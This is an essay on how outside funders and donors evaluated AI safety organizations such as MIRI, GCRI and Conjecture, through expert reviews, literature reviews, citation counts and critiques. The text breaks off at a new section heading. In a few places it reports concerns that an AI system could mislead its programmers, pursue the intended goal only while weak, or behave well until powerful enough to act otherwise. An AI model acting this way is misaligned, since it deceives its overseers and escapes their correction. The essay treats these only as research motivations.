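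The main change was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy did not name. The researcher was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation, both in machine learning generally and with at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials and enthusiasm for MIRI's technical research. It would not normally have made such a grant on the basis of this review alone, but it also had its earlier reasons for supporting MIRI. It was also less worried about seeming to endorse MIRI too strongly, because it had by then made several other grants in AI safety.

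The balance of its advisors' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable, but it wrote that the case for the research having a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable had become "much more robust". People justify hits-based research this way, expecting most of it to fail but funding it for the sake of a few large successes. For that purpose, one excellent judge's enthusiasm can matter more than several others' lack of interest. But this depends on how many experts the funder asked, because if it asked enough of them it would eventually find an enthusiast for almost anything. Open Philanthropy didn't give a figure.

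The result that changed Open Philanthropy's mind had been in the original batch, but the outside experts did not get to assess it. They reviewed the two papers that led up to it, which Soares himself did not find compelling, but not the result that made those papers interesting. A temporary request for secrecy, made only because the work was unfinished, was enough to keep MIRI's strongest result from the outside reviewers.

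Gregory had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable. He conceded after the renewal, and the money went to MIRI on Shulman's instructions.

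## Long study of a research agenda by one funder

In its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy also asked whether the research problems MIRI worked on mattered for safety, regardless of the quality of its papers. Both the technical advisors and Dewey considered this question. Dewey's study took roughly 100 hours and included many conversations with MIRI's staff.

According to Open Philanthropy, the advisors generally did not believe that solving the problems on the Agent Foundations list would be crucial for reducing risk. Some thought solutions would help but be hard to reach. They agreed most strongly that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. The consensus did not cover AI that came later or by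 another route, though deep learning came to look like a much more likely path in the following years. Christiano tended to be more hopeful than the other three.

Open Philanthropy published these conclusions in 2016 without the detailed reasoning. Dewey (2017) gave his own reasoning in the middle of the following year, a few months before the larger grant of that October. *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* sets out the case for the agenda and his doubts about it. Colleagues, advisors and MIRI staff had already disputed parts of his draft. He thought some of it was very likely mistaken but didn't know which parts, and he preferred to let outsiders correct an imperfect version.

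### The case for the agenda

Highly reliable agent design was MIRI's name for the research behind all five results that Open Philanthropy had reviewed. In 2022, Rice and Manheim's *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* still called it one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. Dewey described it as an attempt to explain the basics of reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. It covered logical uncertainty and how a system should reason about its own successors, form beliefs about a world that it is part of, and make decisions when other agents can predict or copy it.

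Ideally, the parts would together fully describe an AI system pursuing a goal, without regard to efficiency. The closest existing description was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, and MIRI thought it failed even as an ideal, partly because it treats the agent as separate from the world it reasons about.

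Dewey often came away from conversations with MIRI without a clear statement of why this work was so important. He and Karnofsky eventually settled on a simple argument in their own words:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems nobody will be able to intervene once they are capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
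3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.

Designers should therefore first understand what they are doing, starting with a satisfying theory of reasoning. Dewey compared this to basic science, which has often uncovered important truths because somebody was dissatisfied with the existing explanations. Open Philanthropy spent over 100 hours trying to write more detailed cases for this approach, but Dewey felt that they did not capture MIRI's views very well, and they did not persuade him or his colleagues.

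Dewey accepted much of the simple version. He agreed that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfying, that some systems would pass a point of no return, and that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic. He also thought people should be very worried about any advanced system unless they had a description of its workings that made them confident it was aligned. He mainly doubted whether MIRI's research would supply that description.

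In the comments, Soares called the argument a decent summary but reworded the third premise. He thought many mistakes that look small early in the design process would make a system extremely difficult to align later. His example was an early 1970s choice about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later. He did not think the code would have to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought a serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working at all. It could also leave the system so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to use it, but they might still be unable to fix it in any reasonable time.

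This version is easier to believe because it does not depend on one unnoticed mistake causing a disaster. It also changes the theory's purpose, because if developers can see the problem, theory helps by making it possible to fix in time. A funder then has to compare theory with every other way of fixing the problem.

Soares also wanted less emphasis on dangers nobody has thought of, and said MIRI often focused on failures that were easy to foresee. This puzzled Dewey, because Soares's own example, the work on logical uncertainty, was not aimed at any particular failure. A further reply on MIRI's behalf listed some failures MIRI had in mind, such as that a system could have an incentive to mislead its programmers, or could pursue a goal that matches the intended one only while the system is weak. MIRI expected a better general understanding to help with many of these at once, so there was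 usually no simple match between a research problem and a failure.

### Would the theory apply to real systems?

Dewey put the chance that the work would apply to advanced AI at about 25%, with a question mark. He had looked for cases in which a complete set of axioms for some aspect of reasoning had helped somebody predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system, and found none. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but this is a much weaker claim than MIRI's. He also thought that MIRI's descriptions might require too much computation to use, or rely on the wrong concepts. It may be possible to describe a neural network that predicts its next input as an approximation to an ideal predictor, but the description might not help anybody understand how the network could fail.

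A large part of the 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite unlike the systems of 2017, and he did not know how to gather much evidence about that.

Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test because it mostly combined ideas the field was already using. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose theories helped later engineers choose the right tools for a problem. Bayesian arguments are useful in machine learning even though few practical systems follow Bayes' rule exactly, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be similarly useful. Another commenter, Kaj, suggested a comparison with temporal logic, which programmers use when several processes share the same data. They can use it to specify exactly what the software should do, for example that a process that requests a resource will eventually get it. The logic leaves out most of what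 matters about the software, but it still helps prevent one notoriously difficult kind of error.

These replies answer the demand for a *complete* description fairly well, because a partial theory can clearly be worth having. But they don't give the missing example of MIRI's own theory helping with a real system. Dewey suggested looking for one by trying to use MIRI's ideas to find out how a program like AlphaGo might fail. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, has to evaluate positions whose consequences it cannot fully calculate, which is a kind of logical uncertainty. He thought attempts to apply this sort of theory were most likely to raise his estimate, and outsiders could have judged the outcome without sharing MIRI's intuitions.

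### What other researchers thought, and the alternatives

He was also concerned that the work had few strong advocates among AI researchers, including among those he considered thoughtful about alignment. Because of this and his doubts about applicability, he thought there was about a 20% chance that the research would significantly help people build aligned AI if it reached a high level of maturity and there was relatively little other alignment research.

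Dewey considered whether the lack of interest was due to MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual writing style. He thought these explained some of it. But the paper reviewers had mostly described MIRI's questions and conclusions accurately, and some had praised Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which suggests that they hadn't dismissed MIRI on sight. Other topics that MIRI had promoted, such as how to give a system the right values and how to make it accept correction, had attracted academics, including Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. If researchers had simply been prejudiced against MIRI, we would expect them to have avoided these topics too.

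One commenter with four years in the field objected that most AI researchers had never heard of the problems, so their silence meant little. This is a fair point about the field as a whole, but Dewey relied mainly on the technical advisors, who knew the problems and had discussed them with him at length. He called their assessment probably the biggest single piece of evidence on this point. His estimate therefore partly repeats theirs, and a donor should not count the two as independent opinions.

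Dewey's last reservation was that a different kind of research seemed more promising than MIRI's, a view to which he gave about 75%. He was impressed by a family of approaches, based largely on Christiano's writing, in which developers train a system to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. It would not need a perfect grasp of human values, since even a vague grasp would be enough to recognize that people do not want it to kill them. Dewey also thought that if MIRI was right about the need for deeper theory, some early failures would probably reveal this before systems became dangerous. He admitted that other failures might not appear in time, because a system could behave well until it was powerful enough to act otherwise.

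The comparison lowered his estimate that MIRI's research would be very helpful to around 10%. He did not show how he combined the figures. If 75% is read as the chance that the alternative works, and MIRI's theory helps only when it fails, simple multiplication gives

$$0.20 \times (1 - 0.75) = 0.05,$$

or 5%, assuming the two are independent. Dewey's higher figure is consistent with his remark that parts of MIRI's theory might turn out to be necessary for the alternative as well.

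Some commenters thought he was comparing an old idea with one that few people had yet criticized. One estimated that Christiano's approach had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's. Wei Dai asked how a system restricted to methods its human overseer trusts could keep up with rivals whose makers did not care about safety. Christiano replied that his approach was easier to criticize because it was more concrete, and that he was already writing code. He added that many of its problems would also arise for MIRI. Logical induction, for example, has reliability problems much like those of machine learning. He saw this as a reason to work on the shared difficulties before decision theory or logical uncertainty.

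The commenters were right that nobody had tested the alternative much, and Dewey conceded that their point had some merit. But it hardly affects his 20% figure, which he reached before making the comparison.

### From a 10% chance to a funding decision

The 10% estimate was conditional on the research reaching a high level of maturity. Open Philanthropy had judged progress so far to be limited, so the chance that a grant would lead to safer AI was lower still. Even after so much study, Dewey's estimate depended partly on his trust in MIRI's researchers. He considered them thoughtful and dedicated, with a good record of thinking about the risks of AI, and wrote that it would be wrong to put the chance that they were closer to the truth than he was as low as 1%.

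A 10% chance of significantly helping with a possible catastrophe could justify a lot of money, but Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's current grants in this area to come from drawing more technically skilled people into the field. MIRI's agenda was worse for this than other safety research because few AI researchers liked it. However, the work had few other likely funders, and MIRI was ready to expand it. Dewey concluded that somebody should support enough of the work to find out whether it was more important than it looked. MIRI was already about the right size for that, so he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

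One reader thought this conclusion was too timid. He wrote that he would want as many people as were available on the problem, even with only a 10% chance of making the difference. A comment on *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quoted Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, who argued for a portfolio of approaches. She thought MIRI was useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Her argument supports keeping one such group going, but it gives little guidance on how large the group should be.

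### Inferential distance

MIRI used *inferential distance* to explain why a careful reader could study its agenda for so long and still not be convinced. The term means the number of background steps between what a listener already accepts and the claim they have to judge. If the listener is missing too many steps, a sound argument can seem arbitrary or empty, and a short explanation will not help.

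In his forum exchange with Gregory in 2016, Soares wrote that he had expected a large gap with most of the advisors, because MIRI had not talked much with them about the reasoning behind its agenda. The size of the gap with Dewey surprised him, because Dewey had worked with MIRI before and had done alignment research at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and the two had spent a lot of time trying to understand each other. Soares concluded that MIRI's ways of choosing problems were less obvious to good researchers than he had thought. He added that MIRI had been thinking about these problems for over a decade and had ruled out many obvious approaches, so its views rested on long chains of reasoning.

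Part of the trouble began with Dewey's early questions, such as which specific failure an AI system would show if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer, when he should have said that MIRI did not choose its problems that way. MIRI later tried again to explain its work publicly. Its *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced that researcher Jessica Taylor had written up the main motivations for the work.

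Inferential distance is a real obstacle, and Dewey used it to explain one case. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant step forward in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up. He attributed their lack of interest to social dynamics and poor communication. He believed this mainly because a very small number of philosophers had seriously evaluated the work, and his conversations with them had left him confident in it. He knew of no such group for highly reliable agent design. The qualified outsiders who had examined it most closely were his own advisors, and most of them were unconvinced.

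A group whose work is weak could use the same explanation just as easily. It can tell any unpersuaded reader that they need more background, without ever saying how much would be enough. One way to test the claim is to have the reader state the group's argument and let the group judge whether the statement is accurate. Soares wrote in 2016 that he should have done this with Dewey much more. Dewey did it publicly in 2017, and Soares accepted his statement with amendments. By then Dewey understood at least the basic case, and he still gave it 10%. MIRI could still say that he lacked the intuitions that come from years of failed attempts. This may be true, but a funder has no way to tell such intuitions from a mistake that a small group of colleagues shares.

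Karnofsky had faced the same problem with MIRI several years earlier, when it was called the Singularity Institute and he was co-executive director of GiveWell. GiveWell (2010) published his early doubts about the institute and his promise to learn more, and he interviewed its staff the next year. For a long time he gave his objections little weight because he thought he might be misunderstanding the subject. He grew more confident after many discussions with the institute's supporters and with non-supporters who he believed understood the issues well. In May he published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), in which he declined to recommend the institute to donors and argued that nobody could dismiss his objections as simple "layman's misunderstandings".

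Karnofsky raised three main objections to the institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. First, he thought a powerful AI built to maximize a "friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous, with a chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. Second, he thought the institute seemed to ignore the difference between an agent, which acts on its conclusions, and a tool such as Google Maps, which displays a route and leaves the choice to the user. Third, he thought its picture of the future was so specific that its theory would probably turn out to be irrelevant. A system administrator replied to the second objection in the comments, arguing that tools tend to become agents because once a program answers a question reliably, it is natural to let it act with as little human input as possible. Luke Muehlhauser,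 the institute's director, had read a draft, and Karnofsky published his response. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or were wrong in ways the institute had not clearly addressed in writing, and outsiders can hardly be blamed for the second kind.

Finding a judge who has the background but no attachment to the group is hard. A commenter on Dewey's post complained that all four advisors had a machine learning background or favored machine learning approaches to alignment, so they might share a blind spot. Another replied that he could think of nobody outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano. The first commenter listed eight other people from MIRI's online research forum and noted that three of them had since joined MIRI. People seldom spend years on an unusual agenda unless it appealed to them at first, and those it appeals to most may end up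 working on it. Their enthusiasm could come from understanding the work better, or it could be the reason they studied it.

This also makes Christiano's relative optimism hard to interpret, and even he thought that the central problems of MIRI's research should not come first. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser described him as developing mathematics that had come out of a MIRI workshop, so he had been sympathetic early on. He later moved toward machine learning and had his own approach to promote. But he understood MIRI's research well enough to contribute to it and then chose to work on something else, so his view is better evidence than that of a committed insider or a reviewer new to the subject.

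## Comparing organizations from the public record

Few donors can hire professors to review papers or spend 100 hours on one agenda, and neither approach compares one group with another. Larks, a hedge fund employee who wrote under a pseudonym on the Effective Altruism Forum, tried to make that comparison. Every year from 2016 to 2021, he read what alignment organizations had published, weighed it against their spending, and advised small donors where to give. He likened the job to a securities analyst's. In his first review, he complained that Open Philanthropy's 2016 report on MIRI did not compare donating to MIRI with donating elsewhere.

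Slate Star Codex's *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* recommended Larks's reviews and advised readers who only wanted his favourites to search the page for "conclusions". Larks had asked people not to do this. In 2018 he printed his own donation decisions in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their minds before seeing his.

### How the reviews worked

Larks concentrated on papers and gave little attention to conferences or public outreach, because papers were easier to measure. He also thought progress would come mainly from persuading AI researchers, which takes good technical work. In 2016 he judged each paper by how much it contributed to particular questions, such as how an AI system should handle moral uncertainty, and by whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. When several organizations had contributed to a paper, he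 assumed the first author had done most of the work.

He then looked at the organization's budget and estimated how urgently it needed money. His measure in 2018 was

$$\text{years of reserves} = \frac{\text{cash and grants}}{\text{next year's budget} - \text{committed annual funding}}.$$

At the end of 2020, MIRI had about $13.4 million in cash and pledges and planned to spend about $6.5 million the next year. At that rate, the money would last about 2.1 years. Larks thought one year was plenty of time to raise more. He also disliked large reserves because they free a charity from having to convince its donors.

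The last step was a matter of judgment. In his 2017 conclusion, Larks wrote that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and had weighed productivity against resources subjectively. *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review* praised him for this, and for not merely counting papers. But its author also thought it very difficult to say which research from 2012 or 2018 had advanced the field, even with years of hindsight. If so, it is hard to check whether Larks judged the research well.

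Another reason for Larks to read papers instead of counting them was that, as AI safety gained money and respect, it also attracted a lot of weak work, including many papers that he summarized as "just use ML to learn ethics". He thought peer review was "extremely bad" at dealing with this problem. One reader objected that the simple idea might be right and deserved a serious refutation. Larks admitted that people he respected sometimes admired papers he considered rubbish, and at other times argued persuasively against papers he had liked.

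Larks did not generally check proofs, and in 2016 he said he hadn't really followed the mathematics of *Inductive Coherence*, one of the papers Open Philanthropy had sent out for review. That same year he called logical induction "very impressive", well before the expert review that led Open Philanthropy to increase its funding. He was not quite an outsider, since he had once been a summer fellow at MIRI and had friends there, as he disclosed.

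The method worked best on similar groups that published freely. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and the much smaller Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) both studied a range of threats to humanity and mainly wrote about strategy. In 2018 Larks could not tell whether GCRI had produced less than CSER, but GCRI had spent far less, so he donated to it. Even here he had private information from GCRI that he could not disclose, and he warned that it might have affected his conclusion.

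Judging groups by past output favours established ones, and Larks thought this was right. Most of a new organization's value lies in the future, which outsiders are badly placed to assess. He wanted people who knew a new group well to fund it early on. Larger numbers of less expert donors could take over once it had produced easily verified signs of quality, as happens when a start-up goes public. He had noted in 2016 that many new groups already had enough money to run for a few years, and he doubted that a little more would help them build a track record if that money did not.

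This argument assumes that organizations become easier to judge as they get older. MIRI became harder to judge.

### What Larks did about MIRI in 2018

Larks had given to MIRI consistently for many years. In 2017 Larks described MIRI's work as a "long-shot bet" on MIRI's own view of the strategic situation, but thought MIRI was "basically irreplaceable" if that view was correct.

MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy a month before his 2018 review. By his account, it had published "essentially nothing" that year, apart from a few pieces such as a series of blog posts that explained Agent Foundations unusually clearly. A year earlier, he had understood that MIRI would do secret research largely in addition to its existing programme. He also knew of something that MIRI had decided in 2010 not to publish, for similar reasons. As far as he knew, MIRI had never released it, and he wondered whether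 everyone had forgotten it. The new policy also kept results private unless MIRI decided to release them, so others could be forgotten too.

MIRI expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019, and Larks thought no other group he reviewed had a larger budget, except perhaps the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Outsiders could now learn almost nothing about whether MIRI used this money well by comparing its output with its budget. Larks thanked MIRI for giving its time generously to try to explain its work, but its explanations could not replace research he could read.

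He considered three ways a donor might still support secret work. One was to rely on researchers with impeccable morals that the donor understood and trusted. He did not think the staff of MIRI, or of many other organizations, met this standard.

Another possibility was for major donors to read the secret research and endorse it, so that small donors could follow them. He wrote that if MIRI had such an arrangement, it was keeping it secret from him, and joked that this was perhaps reassuring about its ability to keep secrets. But a secret arrangement would not help small donors, because they can't follow an endorsement they have never heard of.

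Finally, he asked, without answering, whether donors could hope that employees would leak news of wrongdoing but not dangerous ideas. Even if employees did, donors would learn only about misconduct. Honest researchers can spend years on a dead end without doing anything a colleague would feel obliged to report.

Larks concluded that he could not "in good faith" donate to MIRI that year, citing its large budget and reserves as additional reasons. He chose GCRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, whose work had impressed him with its quality and volume. He also planned to extend his method to individual researchers by paying them for useful work they had already done, with no application process.

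He refused because he objected to paying anyone simply for saying that they do good work. His refusal did not depend on thinking worse of MIRI's research than he had in 2017. He also thought that secret research might be necessary, and he was not sure that anyone was much better placed than MIRI to do it.

### The reviews of 2019 to 2021

Larks took the same view in 2019. MIRI had reported slower progress than it expected that year, but he gave this little weight because he thought such reports mostly show how much an organization likes to sell itself. One reader replied that a somewhat negative report did not look like salesmanship. The reader had a point, since MIRI announced in December 2020, just after Larks published his next review, that its main research direction since 2017 was not making much progress and that it would change course.

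The same reader doubted that secrecy had much reduced outside scrutiny of MIRI. Few outsiders had checked its research even when it was open, and those who did, such as Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, had mostly said they didn't see why it would work. Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had evaluated MIRI and then given it a substantial grant because of logical induction. This is a strong counterexample, even if such evaluations were rare.

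A researcher funded by MIRI suggested a way round the problem. Donors could judge every organization by its public output, whether or not it had other work to show. Some of their money would pay for things they never saw, but this is also true of a charity's administrative costs, and high overheads alone are a poor reason to reject a charity. The suggestion amounts to using public work as a lower bound. If $V$ is the value of an organization's public work, $H$ the value of its hidden work and $B$ its budget, then

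$$\frac{V + H}{B} \geq \frac{V}{B},$$

provided that the hidden work does no harm on balance. A donor could safely support MIRI if $V/B$ alone was better than the alternatives.

The difficulty is the size of $B$. MIRI spent $7.5 million in 2020 and GCRI spent $300,000, so MIRI's public work would have had to be worth 25 times as much as GCRI's to match it per dollar. Larks discussed only three forum posts by MIRI staff for that year. He found them insightful, but wrote that many of MIRI's researchers produced little or nothing for the public and that its nondisclosure policy made MIRI very difficult for him to evaluate.

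He also left out some work that MIRI did publish. A reader of the 2021 review asked why neither it nor the previous one mentioned infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Kosoy, whose earlier draft Open Philanthropy had reviewed. MIRI had listed the theory among its most interesting public work of 2020. Larks replied that on reflection it did seem to be affiliated with MIRI and that he might add it later.

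### Sempere's attempt to use more numbers

Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, examined how much numbers could help donors compare groups that aim to improve the distant future. He mostly skipped the organizations that Larks had covered, so he did not evaluate MIRI. He also left out the Center for Applied Rationality, which MIRI had helped in its early days, and gave only "Private" as his reason.

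Sempere originally hoped to produce estimates like GiveWell's for health charities, though far more uncertain, but he did not get that far. Some of his figures were only budgets and staff counts. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works mainly on preventing extreme suffering, expected to spend $1.83 million in 2021 on the equivalent of 13.7 full-time staff. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had about 19 staff and a budget of roughly $3 million in 2020. These budgets work out to about $134,000 and $158,000 per person, but a donor cannot tell from them what the staff achieved.

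His most ambitious conversion concerned LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers post their work. He assumed that 100 votes on posts were worth two weeks of a researcher's time. The posts of 2020 had received about 40,000 votes, which gives

$$\frac{40{,}000}{100} \times 2 = 800 \text{ researcher-weeks},$$

or about 17 years by his reckoning, from a site with around six staff. He acknowledged that people might have written many of the same posts elsewhere.

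In discussing how to value the best posts of 2018, Sempere noted that MIRI employees had written about a quarter of the most highly upvoted ones. Donors to MIRI had already paid for that work, so an evaluator who credited it in full to both organizations would count it twice. The figure also suggests that MIRI still had a large share of the field's public discussion that year, although Larks, who was mainly looking for papers, found that it had published almost nothing. However, upvotes show that readers liked a post, which doesn't necessarily mean it brought anyone closer to safe AI.

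The numbers were more useful when an organization had published its own reasoning. ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a global disaster, had a public model that gave about 95% confidence that an extra dollar would do more good there than in AI safety. Sempere put in his own estimates and got about 50%. He could say exactly which assumptions he rejected, and readers could challenge his estimates in the same way. But when he asked ALLFED for its staff numbers and budget, he got no answer.

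Elsewhere he had to rely on judgments about people. He classed about five of CSER's researchers as sharing his priorities, about 14 as "unaligned or unproductive", and about four as uncertain. Commenters called this "almost unfairly subjective". For the Future of Humanity Institute he relied mostly on its reputation. For a security think tank at Georgetown University, he was tempted to defer to Open Philanthropy, whose continued funding of the think tank reassured him. He took these shortcuts because all three organizations published more than he could read and judge in the time he had, not because they kept their work secret.

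Sempere warned readers not to base real decisions on the evaluations as they stood. By his own count, he had made significant errors about at least three of the ten items in an earlier post.

### Counting papers and citations

Evaluators can avoid some of this subjectivity by counting publications and citations. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) collected research on the safety of transformative AI, partly to help donors assess organizations by their output. Larks used its figures the same year to report that MIRI ranked third for citations in technical safety research over 2016–2020, though he gave OpenAI the same rank.

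This high ranking is good evidence that other researchers used what MIRI had published, but it is very little evidence of what MIRI was doing with its money in 2020. MIRI had kept most of its research private for the last two of those years, but the period also included logical induction and its other open work from 2016, and papers go on collecting citations long after publication.

Anyone comparing organizations must also decide which papers to count. In the comments on *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a critic argued that selecting papers partly by their authors' motives could favour organizations with a known safety brand. One of the compilers replied that MIRI would state how a paper related to AI safety, which made the connection much easier to see, but acknowledged that this might also mislead a non-expert into seeing more of a connection than existed. MIRI did not always explain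 the connection, as Open Philanthropy's advisors had found with *Inductive Coherence*.

Even a perfect database would not correct for selective release. Suppose one group produces four good papers in a year and publishes all of them, while another produces 20 and publishes four. Both get the same score. If the second group relaxes its policy and publishes ten, its score becomes 2.5 times as high, even though its researchers are working no faster.

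Selective publication can also mislead outsiders about the quality of a group's work. If a group really does withhold its most powerful ideas, its published papers will make it look weaker than it is. A group that wants to impress donors can look stronger by publishing its best results and omitting its failures. Outsiders cannot use citations to distinguish these cases. Citations are more useful for comparing groups that publish nearly everything, and as evidence that a group was once capable of a certain standard of work.

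Counting articles and counting citations can also lead to different conclusions about the same published research. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which compares countries, 30% of the AI safety articles in its dataset had American authors, but 44% of the most cited tenth did. The dataset leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so it is incomplete even for published research.

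### After the last review

Larks's series ended with the 2021 review. He had remarked in 2018 that the field's growth made it increasingly hard for individual donors to keep up, and he regularly apologized for shortcuts he had taken because of his job. By 2021 he also had many conflicts of interest, and another ethical obligation prevented him from disclosing them all. He told readers to assume that he could have a conflict with any organization in the review. These difficulties may have helped to end the series, but he did not give them as reasons for stopping.

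A reader later asked for a 2022 edition, writing that newer overviews of technical alignment research were useful but focused less directly on where to donate. Conjecture launched in April 2022, too late for Larks to cover it.

This kind of comparison was still needed in 2025. The reader who asked for a list of outputs and costs in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* thought that withholding most of its work might be reasonable if MIRI was asking large private donors for money, but that it was a poor strategy for raising substantial sums from the public. Larks similarly left new organizations to people who knew them well until strangers had something to verify.

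The Alignment Journal, a specialist venue, has begun inviting researchers to submit selected papers for review. Its reviews could give donors the expert checks on proofs and originality that Larks did not provide, though only for work that researchers are willing to submit. Donors would still need someone to compare the organizations and their budgets.

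## The anonymous 2023 critique of Conjecture

Larks never covered Conjecture, but in June 2023 two people writing under the name Omega published an outside critique of the company on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), they called most of Conjecture's public research low quality and questioned whether its chief executive, Leahy, was trustworthy. They advised against giving the company more money until it had addressed their main concerns.

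One author was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years of experience, and the other was a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They were writing a series on safety labs that had received more than $10 million a year. They had already covered Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab, and meant to cover Anthropic next. They skipped MIRI because others had already criticized it publicly. They explained that newcomers to the field often chose employers by prominence, while most criticism of the labs stayed in private conversations that junior people never heard.

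Before publishing, the anonymous critics sent a draft to Conjecture and to a small group of experienced alignment researchers at several organizations. They printed Conjecture's reply in full on the same page. Readers could check the verdict on Conjecture's published research by reading that research, but they still could not check anything about the research Conjecture withheld. For the most serious claims about Leahy's conduct, they had only the word of unnamed people.

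### The published research

The critique focused on three pieces of work that Conjecture's leaders had been excited about in the third quarter of 2022. It described one of them, the infohazard policy, as a fairly standard way to divide up information, much like the arrangements at hedge funds or in classified projects, and pointed out that the policy demonstrated no research ability.

The other two were long forum posts. The post on simulators, by two people who shared the pseudonym janus, argued that a sufficiently large language model becomes a kind of simulator that can imitate any of the processes that might have produced the text it is given. The polytope post, by Black, Lee Sharkey and colleagues, proposed describing a neural network by dividing its possible internal states into regions where the network behaves as a simple linear function.

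The critics thought both posts were exploratory, with unclear hypotheses and little evidence, some of it apparently cherry-picked. Neither post made clear how strongly its writers believed each claim. The critics thought all of Conjecture's research combined would not meet the standard for a workshop paper, which must contain original technical research but can be less novel than a full conference paper. They rated two papers from Redwood as more novel and more rigorous than anything from Conjecture. One traces how a small language model predicts which name comes next in a sentence, and the other proposes a method for testing explanations of what a network is doing.

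Readers could check what the critique said about Conjecture's public work, and some did. The critique said that the simulators post ends with confident speculation, for example that a model that adopts the persona of a superintelligent AI will simply be superintelligent. A commenter on LessWrong replied that the post does not end this way and contains no such claim. The sentence stayed in the revised version. It was one of the few specific examples in the critique, so an error here would matter.

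Another commenter complained, fairly, that Omega offered little evidence that Conjecture's research was low quality beyond saying it believed so. Omega wrote nothing about the simulators or polytope posts as precise as the objections Open Philanthropy's reviewers had made to MIRI's paper on delays.

Better support came from a commenter who knew Conjecture's founders from EleutherAI and considered Leahy, the chief executive, a friend. The commenter was unconvinced by the criticisms of Leahy's character but thought only a few of the company's posts, including the one on polytopes, were as good as expected. The commenter also said that the main idea about simulators was older than Conjecture and still not technical enough after another year of work. A friend of Leahy has little reason to disparage his company's research, so this opinion is stronger evidence than the same opinion from a stranger.

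Conjecture also agreed with a mild form of the verdict. In its reply, it conceded that its research output had been weak and said it had already acknowledged this in a public retrospective. There it said it had put too much effort into the simulators post, since experienced researchers had not found the idea helpful. It also said it had spent too much time on clarity and polish, although Omega had found many of the posts hard to understand.

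Readers disagreed about the value of the simulators post. The critique's authors had the impression that most researchers working on language models already thought along similar lines. Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently founded the safety lab Apollo Research, answered that few of them had thought about the details as carefully as janus had. He added that writing down what only a handful of specialists know is a contribution. Another commenter called the post the most important conceptual breakthrough of 2022.

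One commenter, who shared Yudkowsky's pessimism about the whole field, thought Conjecture was "hopelessly confused and doomed to fail" but still ranked it above most other alignment groups. The commenter did not see why anyone should judge such work by the standard of the average machine learning paper. MIRI's defenders had raised a similar objection to outside reviewers in 2016. A conference standard can show whether someone has argued carefully for a claim, but a reader who thinks the usual methods can't solve the problem will not care much about the result.

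### The record of the people

Conjecture had published no peer-reviewed articles, and its leaders had done little alignment research before founding it. Leahy had a computer science degree and had worked professionally in machine learning for two years. Alfour had run a company that developed software for a cryptocurrency. The critique contrasted them with Paul Christiano, who had helped develop a method of training AI systems from human preferences before founding the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

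Several commenters objected that a chief executive's job is to hire good researchers and maintain funding, which does not require publications. The authors replied that they had meant that the team lacked a senior technical expert. Another commenter then named Beren Millidge, who had been at Conjecture until very recently. Facts like these are easy to check, but they are most useful for predicting what a new group will do. Once the group has published a year of work, an evaluator can learn more by reading that work.

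The critique's most precise and best-documented criticism concerns Leahy's announcement in 2019, when he was an undergraduate, that he had replicated OpenAI's language model GPT-2. The critique compared the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on a standard dataset. Leahy had reported 43.79 for his replica, while OpenAI's full-size model scored 18.34 and its smallest version scored 29.41. Leahy had publicly admitted that he had let his training and test data mix and had evaluated a half-trained model. The critique called the project impressive for an undergraduate but took it as a sign of carelessness, and added that its writers had not seen his behaviour change dramatically since. The episode is almost no evidence about research that a different team did three years later.

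### Judging cognitive emulation from outside

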